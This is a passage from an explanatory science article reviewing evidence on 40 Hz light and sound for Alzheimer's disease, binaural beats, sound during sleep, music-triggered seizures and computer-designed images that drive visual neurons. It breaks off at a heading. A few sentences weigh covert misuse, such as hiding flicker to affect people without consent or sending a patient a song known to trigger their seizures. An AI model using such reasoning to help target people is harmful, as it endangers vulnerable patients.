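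The team then tried an ordinary flickering light outside the head on mice bred to develop large amounts of amyloid. One hour at 40 Hz lowered amyloid in the visual cortex by almost 60 per cent, and an hour a day for a week reduced plaques by almost 67 per cent, according to *Gamma Oscillations in Alzheimer's Disease and Their Potential Therapeutic Role*. Other flicker rates had no effect. Iaccarino, Tsai and their colleagues published these results in Nature in 2016.

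In later experiments at the same laboratory, Adaikkan, Middleton and colleagues (2019) gave repeated flicker to two strains of mice whose neurons degenerate. The treated mice kept more neurons and synapses in several brain regions and did better on tests of spatial learning. *Optimal flickering light stimulation for entraining gamma waves in the human brain* reports that when the laboratory added 40 Hz sound to the light, amyloid also fell in the medial prefrontal cortex, far from the visual areas, and memory improved.

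Some other laboratories also found less amyloid after 40 Hz flicker, but Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, lists several failures. In one optogenetic experiment, hippocampal gamma activity and spatial memory changed but the plaques did not, and in another the plaques grew. Rats that received light and sound became more active but did not improve on cognitive tests. Even consistent results in mice would have been weak evidence about patients. There is still no cure for people, although researchers have cured the mouse version of the disease "thousands of times," according to the psychiatry researcher Bryce Mander in The Transmitter.

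### How flicker might clear amyloid

In the proposed mechanism, neurons in the visual cortex first fire in time with the light. This gamma activity is then supposed to affect other cells in ways that reduce amyloid in the brain. According to Alzforum's *Flashy Treatment Synchronizes Neurons, Lowers Aβ in Mice*, the MIT team suggested in 2016 that neurons produced less amyloid while microglia, the brain's immune cells, consumed more of it. The microglia of treated mice had indeed changed shape.

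Tsai later gave up the second half of this explanation. Mice with depleted microglia still lost amyloid after 40 Hz stimulation, and she told The Transmitter that the cells "probably are not very important". In 2024 her group proposed instead that the stimulation increases the flow of cerebrospinal fluid through the brain, and that this fluid washes out amyloid.

Critics questioned the statistics behind the new explanation. One commenter doubted that an experiment on five animals could produce such a small p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing). Stanley Lazic, who writes about statistical errors in neuroscience, thought the team had probably counted related measurements as independent ones. For example, a hundred measurements from each of five mice still make a sample of five, and treating them as five hundred independent results can make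 the p-value too small. Tsai replied that reviewers had checked the methods and the analysis.

Without a settled mechanism, researchers have difficulty knowing what to measure in a patient to check whether the flicker is having the intended effect, although a treatment can work before anyone knows why.

### A response at 40 Hz without entrainment

Supporters of the treatment often treat three claims as one, although the evidence for each is very different. The claims are that the brain responds at 40 Hz, that the light entrains the brain's own gamma rhythm (pulls it into step), and that the disease or the patient's thinking changes as a result.

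The brain almost certainly responds at 40 Hz, and in people the response reaches deep structures. *Visual gamma stimulation induces 40 Hz neural oscillations in the human hippocampus* (2025) analysed recordings from 490 electrode contacts inside the brains of 11 people with severe epilepsy, and found that activity followed the flicker well beyond the early visual areas. These patients' brains may not be typical. Scalp recordings from other volunteers show only small responses in frontal and parietal areas, according to *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health*. The same review reports that in mice, light and sound together significantly increased 40 Hz activity in the hippocampus, but sound alone did not.

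Entrainment is much more doubtful. Soula, Martín-Ávila and colleagues (2023), in *Forty-hertz light stimulation does not entrain native gamma oscillations*, recorded from the visual cortex, the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, which connects the two, in two kinds of Alzheimer's mice. The flicker did not engage the animals' own gamma rhythm in any of these places, and neurons in the hippocampus responded only weakly. Nor did it reliably reduce amyloid. The mice also avoided the light when they could, and the team suggested that this dislike might be one reason it failed to entrain more of the brain. Slower flicker worked better. In a reanalysis of older recordings, visual stimulation at 4 Hz recruited almost half the neurons in the visual cortex and up to a third of those in the hippocampus, according to Alzforum's *Does Flashing Light Really Lower Cortical Amyloid?*

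Tsai and her colleagues replied in *Gamma sensory stimulation and effects on the brain* (2023) that the recordings were consistent with a neuronal response to 40 Hz light. They supported this with new data from people and attributed the amyloid result to technical limitations. One complaint was that Soula's team had pooled mice of different ages, sexes and strains, which could hide a real effect. Researchers at OptoCeutics, a company developing its own 40 Hz lamp, argued that a larger sample might have shown the effect.

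The reply defends the response to the flicker and the effect on amyloid, but not entrainment. Tsai told Alzforum that native gamma rhythms and the oscillations evoked by 40 Hz stimulation "are likely distinct neurophysiological phenomena", but she did not think this was a serious problem for the treatment. Duecker and colleagues had found the same separation in healthy people. Both sides therefore seem to agree that the native and evoked rhythms are probably distinct, and papers that describe the treatment as "gamma entrainment" mostly mean that the brain responds at the rate of the light. The dispute over amyloid in mice is still open.

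### Early trials in people

The first trials in patients were tiny. In one, six people with amyloid in their brains sat in front of a 40 Hz light for two hours a day. After ten days, brain scans showed no reduction in amyloid, though the researchers had not checked whether the light produced a gamma response. In another, ten people with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, received light and sound for four or eight weeks. The level of amyloid in their spinal fluid did not change.

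A three-month pilot trial at MIT was more encouraging. Its report, *Gamma frequency sensory stimulation in mild probable Alzheimer's dementia patients*, covers 15 people with mild disease who used either 40 Hz light and sound or a control setting for an hour a day. The 40 Hz group had less shrinkage of the hippocampus and did better at matching names to faces, as *Gamma Oscillations, Sensory Stimulation, and Glymphatic Function* summarises. With so few people, one or two who happened to decline slowly could have produced these differences.

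Tsai and her MIT colleague Ed Boyden had meanwhile founded a company, Cognito Therapeutics, to develop a headset for use at home. The company's OVERTURE trial enrolled 76 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, 47 in the treatment group and 29 in the sham group. Hajós, Boasso and colleagues, most of whom worked for Cognito, describe the procedure in *Safety, tolerability, and efficacy estimate of evoked gamma oscillation* (2024). Staff first adjusted the brightness and volume for each person while recording an EEG, and admitted only people whose brains showed a clear 40 Hz response. Participants then used the headset for an hour a day for six months. The sham group used the same headset with settings that did not evoke the response.

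| Outcome | Treatment compared with sham | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score for thinking and function (MADCOMS), the main measure of benefit | No significant difference | 0.68 |
| Memory and other thinking skills (ADAS-Cog14) | No significant difference | 0.41 |
| Severity of dementia (CDR-SB) | No significant difference | 0.89 |
| Amyloid on brain scans | No significant difference | 0.32 |
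| Short test of thinking (MMSE) | 76 per cent less decline | 0.04 |
| Daily activities (ADCS-ADL) | 77 per cent less decline | 0.0004 |
| Volume of the whole brain | 69 per cent less loss | 0.005 |

Cognito Therapeutics later advertised the reductions of 76 and 77 per cent as "positive results". These percentages make the differences sound larger than they were. On the 30-point MMSE, the treated group did 2.1 points better than the sham group, so the sham group must have lost about 2.8 points and the treated group about 0.7.

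OVERTURE failed on its main measure of benefit. The other comparisons were exploratory, and Hajós and colleagues did not correct them for the number of outcomes tested. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The MMSE result could easily be due to chance. The result for daily activities is harder to attribute to chance, because its p-value would stay well below 0.05 even after a strict correction for ten tests.

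It has other weaknesses, however. The sham group was older, averaging 76 years compared with 70, and had more severe dementia at the start. Hajós and colleagues adjusted for age and starting scores, but with 27 people in the sham group it is hard to know whether the adjustment removed the whole difference. Only 53 people completed the trial. Of the 70 people in the analysis, 20 had too little amyloid for a positive scan, so many of them may not have had Alzheimer's disease. The apparent benefit for daily activities was about twice as large in these people as in those with positive scans, 10.5 points compared with 5.0. Hajós and colleagues take this as a sign that the headset might help patients without a confirmed diagnosis. It seems at least as likely that the sham group was declining faster for other reasons.

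A later analysis of the 53 people who finished the trial expressed the results as delays in decline. Practical Neurology's *Gamma Wave Sensory Stimulation May Slow Alzheimer Disease Progression* (2025) reports a delay of 4.8 months in the loss of daily activities over the six-month trial. The delay on the MMSE was no longer statistically significant. The reported delays grew during an extension of the trial, but by then participants knew they were receiving the real treatment.

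### HOPE

OVERTURE was too small to settle whether the treatment worked, so Cognito began a larger trial, HOPE, in 2023. The company dropped the combined score that had failed in OVERTURE and chose two new main measures, one of function and one of thinking, following advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Participants used the headset, now called Spectris, for about an hour a day for 12 months. Someone who never missed a session would have seen more than 50 million flashes.

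The company presented the results in Boston on 16 November 2026. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Kombinierte Licht- und Klangstimulation gegen Alzheimer verfehlt Studienziel* (2026), drawing on a news report in Nature, reports 673 participants and no significant advantage over sham treatment. Picower Institute's *Mild Alzheimer's patients benefit from 40Hz sensory stimulation in national clinical trial*, an announcement from Tsai's own institute at MIT, reports 663 participants but also says that the trial missed its main goal. The other ten people may have enrolled but not been included in the analysis.

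This is the best available evidence on whether 40 Hz stimulation changes the course of the disease, and it is negative for patients as a whole. A year of daily stimulation did not measurably change how well people could think or look after themselves. None of the human studies described here found a reduction in amyloid. So although researchers can reliably produce a strong and precisely timed response in the visual cortex, that response need not lead to a lasting change in the rest of the brain.

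Light and sound may be able to do more than they did in HOPE, which tested a single rate in people whose brains were already degenerating. Improving such a brain may be much harder than disturbing a healthy one.

### The result in mild disease

Cognito had planned in advance to analyse people with mild and moderate disease separately. The 268 people with moderate disease did not benefit. Among the 395 with mild disease, the treated patients declined 56 per cent more slowly than the sham group in daily activities and 47 per cent more slowly on CDR-SB, the measure of dementia severity. Both differences were statistically significant, but some other measures showed no significant benefit. MIT News' *Device that uses light and sound may slow Alzheimer's symptoms* quotes Tsai as telling the Boston Globe, "It's incredible." Cognito plans to apply for FDA approval.

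The independent experts Nature consulted were more reserved. *Alzheimer, la terapia con luci e suoni non funziona* (Natali, 2026) reports that the neurologist Eric McDade called the overall result negative and said any further research should focus on people with milder impairment.

Cognito planned the analysis in advance, so it could not search the data for whichever group happened to do well, but the result could still be due to chance. With two groups and several measures, a useless treatment has many opportunities to look effective, so researchers normally treat subgroup results as exploratory once a trial has missed its main goal.

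It is also puzzling that the trial as a whole showed no benefit if the mild group gained so much. That group made up 60 per cent of the participants, so even if the headset did nothing for the others, the overall average should have kept more than half of the gain. Perhaps scores in moderate disease vary too much for that gain to be detected. Or perhaps treated patients with moderate disease did worse than those on sham, in which case chance would explain both results more simply than a headset that helps one group and harms the other. Average scores for each group, in points, would help distinguish these possibilities.

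OVERTURE gives the mild-group result some support, since its clearest difference was also in daily activities, but it found no difference on CDR-SB. The mild-group result justifies another trial in people with mild disease, but it is too weak to show that the treatment works.

Cognito's strongest figures come from 169 people with mild disease who used the headset at least 70 per cent of the intended time, and whose loss of daily activities was 82 per cent slower. Tsai sees this as evidence that patients benefit more when they keep up with the treatment. But people who manage to use a device every day may be healthier or have more help at home, and might have declined more slowly anyway. Comparing them with equally diligent people in the sham group reduces this problem, but if the real stimulation causes more discomfort, the patients who persisted with it would be a more select group than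 those who persisted with the sham.

### Side effects and adherence

The real stimulation caused more discomfort than the sham in OVERTURE. Ten of the 46 people who received it had headaches that their doctors attributed to the device, compared with three of 28 in the sham group. Seven treated people and nobody in the sham group developed tinnitus, a ringing or buzzing in the ears. Most side effects were mild, but one treated person had a severe episode of confusion. The paper lists no seizures among the side effects, but the trial excluded anyone with a history of them, so this is weak evidence about the risk to the general public.

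Some participants could have guessed from these side effects that they had the real treatment, which might have influenced how they or their carers answered questions about daily life. But when researchers asked, 85 per cent of participants and 76 per cent of carers said they were unsure which version the participant had.

People who completed OVERTURE used the headset for at least 45 minutes on 85 per cent of days, with slightly lower use in the treatment group than in the sham group. This figure excludes the more than one in four participants who stopped early, mostly because they or their carer withdrew consent. The Picower Institute reports that patients in HOPE tolerated the headset well and that no unexpected harm from it was found. If the 169 regular users include people on sham, only 43 per cent of the mild group reached the 70 per cent threshold, which would be much poorer adherence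 than in OVERTURE.

Some patients did not keep up an hour of treatment a day, even though they were willing, seriously ill and had a carer to help them. Someone who needed months of exposure to affect people without their consent would have to hide the flicker in something those people already watched. Some people choose to use 40 Hz light without a diagnosis or a doctor. OptoCeutics was already selling its table-top lamp for about $2,000 as a "general wellness" product while it was recruiting for a clinical trial of the device.

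## Sound: beats, tones during sleep, and seizures set off by music

Sound is harder to avoid than a flickering screen, because people can't close their ears and their brains keep responding to sound during sleep. A sudden loud noise makes nearly everyone flinch, but the sender can control little else about the response. Claims of finer control mostly involve rhythm. Sellers of binaural beats promise calm or concentration from a pair of tones, and sleep researchers have tried to strengthen memories by playing quiet clicks to people as they sleep. Music can also set off seizures in a very small number of people.

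### A beat that exists only in the head

Suppose a listener wears headphones that play a 400 Hz tone in the left ear and a 410 Hz tone in the right. If the two waves start in step, after 50 milliseconds the left one has completed 20 cycles and the right one 20.5, so they are out of step. After 100 milliseconds they have completed 40 and 41 cycles and are in step again. They fall out of step and back ten times a second, and the listener hears a tone that throbs at 10 Hz.

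Each ear receives a steady tone, and the beat arises in the superior olivary complex, the first part of the brainstem to receive signals from both ears. This region normally uses small differences in timing between the ears to locate sounds. Ingendoh, Posny and Heine (2023) report in *Binaural beats to entrain the brain?* that both tones must be below about 1,000 Hz, because the auditory pathway can't follow the separate cycles of a higher tone. If the tones differ by more than about 30 Hz, people hear two tones and no beat.

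Mixing the same tones before they reach the ear produces an ordinary beat, also called a monaural beat. The two waves add up as follows, where *t* is the time in seconds:

sin(2π · 400*t*) + sin(2π · 410*t*) = 2 cos(2π · 5*t*) · sin(2π · 405*t*)

The result is a 405 Hz tone whose loudness depends on the size of the cosine term. That term completes five cycles a second and reaches full size twice in each cycle, so the sound swells ten times a second. An ordinary beat is therefore in the sound itself, just as flicker is in the light.

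The evidence that brain rhythms follow binaural beats is inconsistent. People who promote the beats say that this happens and that the listener's mood or thinking changes to match. Ingendoh and her colleagues reviewed 14 EEG studies of healthy adults, with 4 to 47 participants each. Five supported the claim that brain rhythms follow the beat, eight contradicted it and one had mixed results. Three of the five supporting studies compared the beats only with silence, so any sound could have produced their results. Six of the eight contradicting studies compared the beats with another sound, such as noise or a steady tone.

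In *Binaural Beats through the Auditory Pathway*, Orozco Perez, Dumas and Lehmann (2020) had sixteen people listen to binaural and ordinary beats at 7 and 40 Hz, for eight minutes each. They averaged many stretches of EEG timed to the sound and found a response at the beat rate for both kinds. At 40 Hz, the response to ordinary beats was about 6.3 decibels stronger, or roughly four times the power. Ingendoh and colleagues cite this study as finding the opposite at 40 Hz, apparently because one sentence in the paper contradicts its statistics.

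Most of the other studies measured the total strength of a rhythm, which a small response hardly affects, but averaging can reveal such a response. The results may therefore conflict less than they seem. The brain probably responds weakly to each beat while its own rhythms continue much as before, which would not be entrainment.

There is even less evidence that the beats change mood. Participants in the 2020 experiment felt no more relaxed or absorbed during either kind of beat than during silence. *Binaural Beat* (López-Caballero and Escera, 2017) also reported no effect on heart rate or skin conductance.

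*Effects of self-administered binaural beats on meditative and introspective states* (Amd, 2026) reports more favourable results. Participants listened for five minutes and rated how they felt. In an experiment with 118 people, 6 Hz beats raised ratings of calm and focus by more than 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), which is a fairly large effect. But the comparison groups heard plain noise or nothing, so participants could probably tell whether they were getting the special sound, and people who expect to feel calmer often say they do. Amd also did not test ordinary beats, so the effect might not depend on the tones reaching separate ears.

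Other summaries are inconclusive. *Music and binaural beat interventions for young adults*, a 2026 review, reports moderate improvements in sleep, mood and stress, but it combines studies of binaural beats with studies of music, which many people find relaxing even without binaural beats. *Effect of Inaudible Binaural Beats Stimulation Timing and Task Performance Level* (2026) cites experiments in which the beats improved memory and others in which they had no effect or made performance worse.

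Binaural beats would be of little use to someone trying to control a listener's brain. They work only through headphones, because loudspeakers mix the tones in the air, and they drive the cortex less than an ordinary pulsing sound does.

### Clicks timed to slow waves

In deep sleep, neurons across the cortex fall silent together and then become active together, about once a second. In an EEG this appears as a slow wave, with a trough when the neurons are silent and a peak when they are active. Short bursts of faster activity called sleep spindles, at about 12 to 15 Hz, tend to occur near the peaks. Many researchers think this combination helps the brain store what a person learned during the day.

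In closed-loop stimulation, a computer reads the sleeper's EEG in real time, detects a trough, and plays a 50-millisecond click of noise as the wave rises towards its next peak. Sounds played at a fixed rhythm would instead reach some waves at the peak and others in the trough.

Ngo, Martinetz and colleagues (2013), in *Auditory Closed-Loop Stimulation of the Sleep Slow Oscillation Enhances Memory*, tested this on 11 people. For three and a half hours, the computer played two clicks after each trough, 1.075 seconds apart, to coincide with the next two peaks. On another night it detected the waves in the same way but played nothing. With the clicks, a run of three slow waves appeared where there was normally one. The total number of slow waves did not increase, so the clicks seem to have grouped and enlarged the existing waves.

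The participants learned 120 pairs of words before sleeping. They remembered 22.2 more pairs in the morning than in the evening after a night with clicks, and 13.0 more after a silent night. Scores rose overnight because the evening test also showed them the correct answers. In a further experiment with seven people, the team deliberately mistimed the clicks. This broke up the runs of slow waves, and memory was no better than after a silent night.

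### The waves grew but memory did not

Six years later, Henin, Borges and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 people in *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation Enhances Sleep Oscillations But Not Memory Performance* (2019). They translated the German word pairs into English and kept the staff testing memory from knowing which night had the clicks. The clicks again produced runs of slow waves and stronger spindles, but participants gained 23.9 pairs with the clicks and 25.0 without them. Clicks during an afternoon nap also did not help 12 other people remember word pairs or find their way around a virtual city.

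The gain after a night with clicks was nearly the same in both experiments, but after the silent night Henin's participants gained almost twice as many pairs as Ngo's. Perhaps Ngo's 11 participants happened to do badly on their silent nights, which would have made the clicks look helpful. Henin and colleagues offer other possible reasons, including that their participants' slow waves were a little slower, so the second click may have come slightly too early.

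Researchers have since combined the results of such studies and reached very different conclusions. Stanyer, Baniqued and colleagues (2022) analysed 16 studies in *The impact of acoustic stimulation during sleep on memory and sleep architecture*. Harlow, Jané and colleagues (2023) analysed 12 studies of word pairs, with 206 participants, in *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*. They also discussed an earlier analysis by Wunderlin and colleagues. The table gives the estimated effect of sound on memory in standard deviations. A positive number means people remembered more with the sound.

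| Analysis | Estimate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wunderlin and colleagues, all studies | 0.25 | −0.02 to 0.53 |
| Wunderlin and colleagues, timed sounds in younger people | 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| Stanyer and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.06 to 1.30 |
| Harlow and colleagues, trend in 2013 | 0.99 | 0.49 to 1.49 |
| Harlow and colleagues, trend in 2021 | −0.39 | −0.73 to −0.05 |

The figure of 0.68 is probably too high because it includes an effect of 3.68 for Ngo's experiment. Harlow's team repeated that calculation by the same method and got 1.07.

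The decline in the estimated effect on memory between 2013 and 2021 is more troubling. Harlow's team checked whether any of eight features of the studies explained it, including the participants' age, the timing of the sounds and whether the staff knew which nights had the sounds, but none did. People's brains can't have changed much in eight years, so the most likely explanation is that the early results overstated the effect by chance. The negative estimate for 2021 doesn't show that well-timed clicks harm memory, since it depends on a few small studies.

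In the memory test, the number of word pairs a person retained on one night had almost no correlation (0.01) with the number they retained on another. A measure this unreliable can easily produce a large difference by chance when a study has only 10 or 20 participants. Harlow's team also estimates that 34 per cent of participants noticed the sounds at some point, so they could have known which night had the sounds.

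The effect on slow waves is much better established. Harrington and Cairney (2021), in *Sounding It Out*, report it in healthy children and adults, children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and adults with depression or mild cognitive impairment. *Performance of an Ambulatory Dry-EEG Device for Auditory Closed-Loop Stimulation* (2018) describes about 1,000 nights of recordings from 90 people who wore an EEG headband at home. Their slow waves grew after a click but returned to normal within about five seconds, and ten nights of clicks had no more effect than one. The researchers could not rule out that the larger waves were responses to the sound rather than true slow waves.

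As with 40 Hz light and sound for Alzheimer's disease, researchers can reliably change a brain rhythm that seems to matter, but the expected benefit is hard to find.

### Replaying a sound linked to a memory

Another method, targeted memory reactivation, uses sound to strengthen particular memories. People hear a sound while they learn something, and the experimenter quietly plays it again while they sleep. In a 2009 experiment, Rudoy and colleagues showed people pictures of objects at different places on a screen, each with a matching sound, then replayed some of the sounds during deep sleep. On waking, people remembered the places of the objects whose sounds had been replayed more accurately than the places of the others.

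*Promoting memory consolidation during sleep*, a 2020 meta-analysis, combined 91 experiments with 2,004 participants. It found that replaying cues during sleep improved memory by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.38. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical score with replayed cues would beat about 61 per cent of scores without them. The effect is small, but the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence that timed clicks help memory. The analysis includes some experiments with smells, though most of the later ones it describes use sound.

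The replayed sounds helped during deep sleep and the lighter stage before it. The analysis found no benefit during rapid eye movement sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, or while people were awake. The kind of memory may also matter. Denis and Payne (2024), in *Targeted Memory Reactivation during Nonrapid Eye Movement Sleep*, showed 31 people scenes that contained either a neutral or an unpleasant object. Replaying sounds linked to the objects improved memory only for the neutral ones.

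This effect is unusually precise because the experimenter chooses which memory to strengthen. It is only partly direct, because although the sleeper doesn't evaluate a message, the sound works through what the person learned earlier and would mean nothing to someone else. A sender would first have to teach the person something while the person is awake, or know which sounds already went with which memories. Strengthening a memory is also very different from changing a belief, although researchers have tried the method alongside therapy for phobias and training meant to weaken stereotypes.

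### Why the sender would need an EEG

A bedside speaker alone can't time its clicks to the rising part of a slow wave. According to *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep*, a 2026 review, the right moment is about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the computer detects the trough. This timing requires a live EEG, so the sleeper has to wear electrodes. People have done this at home with headbands, so it is practical with a willing user, but it would be hard to do in secret.

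Replayed sounds need less exact timing, because they only have to be played during the right stage of sleep. Researchers usually check the stage with an EEG, though a few experiments have managed without one. The results are less dependable outside the laboratory. *Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home* (2019) found that the results depended on whether people's sleep was disturbed and how used to the sounds people were.

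Sound can also make sleep worse, and this doesn't require such equipment. In *Random auditory stimulation during sleep disturbs traveling slow waves and declarative memory* (Roüast, Kumral and colleagues, 2026), people heard sounds at random moments during an afternoon nap. They had less deep sleep and fewer slow waves than in a silent nap, and they remembered less afterwards. Those whose sleep suffered more also tended to remember less. A phone that made quiet noises all night might have the same effect, at least until its owner noticed and turned it off.

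### Seizures set off by music

In musicogenic epilepsy, music triggers seizures. Hanif and Musick (2021), in *Reflex Epilepsy*, estimate that about 1 person in 10 million has it. By that estimate, it is 2,500 times rarer than light-induced seizures, though doctors may miss cases because few patients would suspect that music triggered their seizures.

*Musicogenic seizures in temporal lobe epilepsy* (Bratu, Nica and colleagues, 2023) describes two patients in Bucharest. One, a 30-year-old woman, had seizures when she heard music she liked. In hospital, a favourite song set off two seizures within 15 seconds. Both began in her right temporal lobe, which contains the auditory cortex and structures involved in memory and emotion. Surgeons removed much of that lobe, and three years later she was still free of seizures.

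The other patient, a 40-year-old woman, reacted to current radio hits that had no special meaning for her. She had one seizure after 15 minutes of assorted hits and a second seizure 40 seconds after hearing a song she already suspected was a trigger. Her blood contained high levels of an antibody that seems to weaken inhibition between neurons. After treatment for this, even long exposure to the same music did not cause a seizure.

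The triggers vary widely between patients. *The neuroscience of music perception* (2025) mentions single pieces, genres, instruments and composers. Some patients have seizures when they just think of a tune, and others only when they perform it. Emotion is often, but not always, involved. In one analysis that Bratu and colleagues cite, familiarity or emotion accounted for almost 30 per cent of music-induced seizures. In a brain-imaging study that Hanif and Musick describe, emotionally charged music provoked a seizure and activated several regions in the right half of the brain, while neutral music activated only the right auditory cortex and caused no seizure.

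Seizures from flicker depend on simple features of the light that are dangerous for many patients. They often begin within seconds and mostly affect children and teenagers. Musicogenic seizures, by contrast, typically first occur at around age 28 and can take several minutes of listening to develop. The content of the music matters in many cases, and a tune in the mind can trigger a seizure without any sound, so the effect is less direct than that of a strobe.

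A few people have seizures from plain sounds, usually a sudden noise, and these seizures start quickly. In the largest review that Bratu and colleagues cite, music was the only trigger in 78 per cent of patients, while other sounds were the only trigger in 4 per cent.

Someone who knew which song triggered a patient's seizures could presumably send it to the patient, much as Rivello sent Eichenwald a strobing image. The recording would be harmless to almost everyone else, and no filter could identify it as dangerous without information about the patient.

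### No known counterpart of the *Pokémon* broadcast

There seems to be no well-documented case of a sound causing seizures in many people at once. Hanif and Musick report that visual triggers account for 75 to 80 per cent of reflex seizures, which a particular stimulus or activity reliably sets off. Seizures set off by sound could be reported less often because of anatomy, the sounds people happen to hear, or a lack of research.

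The rarity of musicogenic epilepsy explains much of it. If 1 person in 10 million has the condition, an audience of 7 million, the largest estimate for the *Pokémon* episode, would contain fewer than one patient on average. Even if the condition were a hundred times more common, the audience would include about 70 patients, and most of them would need different music to trigger a seizure.

Anatomy probably explains why rhythmic sound doesn't have the same effects as flicker. A flash that fills the view can make a large area of visual cortex fire in step. The auditory cortex is smaller, but it can follow a rhythm, as the response to 40 Hz beats shows, so the difference must arise at a later step. Perhaps too little cortex responds together, or inhibition limits the response better than it does in the visual cortex of photosensitive people. Nobody seems to have compared the two senses closely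 enough to say.

Lack of exposure is a weaker explanation, because people listen to drum rolls, alarms, engines and dance music for hours, often in large crowds, and radio has had audiences of millions for about a century. If ordinary pulsing sounds caused seizures in 1 person in 4,000, someone would almost certainly have noticed. But television had also been popular for decades before anyone filled the screen with red and blue flashes at 12 Hz, and an equally unusual sound may not have been broadcast yet.

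Researchers have also searched much less thoroughly for seizures set off by sound than for those set off by light. Doctors routinely use a flashing lamp to test for photosensitivity, but they have no equivalent test with sound. Even Amd's experiment with 118 people would probably have missed a susceptibility as common as 1 in 1,000, and most experiments on beats and sleep were much smaller. The absence of a known mass seizure is good evidence that everyday sound is safe for nearly everyone, but much weaker evidence about sounds that nobody has tried.

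## Images and sentences computed to drive chosen brain areas

There are too many possible images to find the most powerful one by testing them all. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, calculate that a patch of 100 by 100 black or white pixels can form about 10³⁰¹⁰ different images. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used computers to search for images that excite a chosen group of neurons. They start with the brain response they want and work back to the image, whereas the makers of the *Pokémon* episode learned what their images did only after making them.

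### How the method works

Researchers first show a person or an animal hundreds or thousands of pictures and record the brain's response to each. In people, they usually use fMRI, which divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue about 2 millimetres across.

Next, researchers fit an encoding model, which takes a picture and predicts the brain's response to it. There is too little scan data to train such a model from scratch, so most teams start with an artificial neural network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs. For each picture, the network calculates thousands of numbers, called features, that reflect anything from edges to parts of faces. A simple encoding model predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of these features, with weights chosen to fit the recorded responses as closely as possible. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and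 Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used about 78,000 features for each frame of a film.

Finally, a computer searches for a picture with a high predicted response in the target region:

*x*ₘₐₓ = argmaxₓ (1/|*R*|) · Σᵥ *f*ᵥ(*x*)

Here *x* is a picture, *R* is the target region, |*R*| is the number of voxels in it, and *f*ᵥ(*x*) is the model's predicted response in voxel *v*. Adding up the predictions for every voxel in the region (Σᵥ) and dividing by |*R*| gives the average predicted response. The picture that makes this average largest (argmaxₓ) is *x*ₘₐₓ.

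Shinkle and Lescroart's search started from random noise. The computer calculated how changing each pixel would affect the predicted response, changed the picture slightly to raise that response, and repeated this 2,500 times. Other teams search only among pictures an image generator can produce, so their results look more like photographs.

The target can also involve more than one region. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, searched for pictures that would excite two regions together. If *a* and *b* are the predicted average responses of the two regions, the score is

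½(*a* + *b*) − ½|*a* − *b*|

The score always equals the smaller of the two predicted responses, so a strong response in one region can't make up for a weak one in the other. A picture with predicted responses of 2 and 0 scores 1 − 1 = 0, while one with 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The team replaced *b* with −*b* to excite the first region and quieten the second.

A predicted effect is much weaker evidence than a measured one. The search looks for extreme predictions, so it tends to find pictures for which the model's prediction is too high. Models that predict recorded responses equally well can also rely on different features, some of them spurious, according to *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a set of conference abstracts. These differences showed up when researchers used the models to make new images and tested them on real neurons.

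### Beyond natural images in monkeys

The first experiments used monkeys with electrodes in their visual cortex. In *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018) recorded from V4, an area partway along the visual pathway used to recognise objects. They fitted an encoding model to the responses of two monkeys to 640 pictures, then computed five images for each recording site. A site is the tissue around one electrode, which may pick up signals from more than one neuron. At 41 of 62 reliable sites, at least one of the five images produced a stronger response than any of the 640 pictures.

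The full study followed a year later. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the target neurons were about 40 per cent more active on average with the computed images than with natural ones, even though the model's predictions were only about 54 per cent accurate for computed images, compared with nearly 90 per cent for natural ones.

Exciting one site without activating its neighbours was harder. In the 2018 experiment, the computer found no image that even the model predicted would work for 21 of the 62 sites. At 19 of the 62 (31 per cent), the image drove the target site beyond its natural maximum. These images were more selective than those computed without regard to the neighbours, but they did not suppress the neighbours' activity completely. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) claim "unprecedented independent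 control" of whole groups of sites, but call the method "not yet perfect".

Ponce and colleagues used neurons' own firing, rather than an encoding model, to select the images. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to objects. Each experiment began with 40 random grey textures. In every round, the computer kept the ten images that had excited the neuron most and made 30 new ones by mixing and altering the previous set. The experiment continued for as long as the monkey was willing to look, up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

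The computed images became significantly more effective in 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys. The best computed image beat the best natural comparison picture by a statistically significant margin in 24 experiments and lost in one, while the other 21 showed no clear difference. For one neuron, the photographs that drew the strongest responses were mostly of monkeys, and the computed image showed a brown object topped by a small pink or brown shape with dark spots. Another site responded slightly more to photographs of a familiar animal-care worker in a mask and gown than to any computed image.

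These comparisons depend on which natural pictures the researchers tried. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses Bashivan's recordings, describes the 640 pictures as greyscale images of computer-drawn objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. Better photographs might have narrowed the gap. However, when Ponce and colleagues tested their method on an artificial neural network, it often produced images that activated the network's units more strongly than any of more than 1.4 million photographs. Perhaps some real neurons also respond best to combinations of features that rarely occur in the world.

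*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes experiments on mice that identified sets of different images that all strongly excite the same neuron. Random changes to a neuron's best image, no larger than the differences between it and the images in the set, produced a response only 55 per cent as strong. Someone designing a picture for such a neuron would have some, but limited, choice about how it looked.

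### Images for human visual areas

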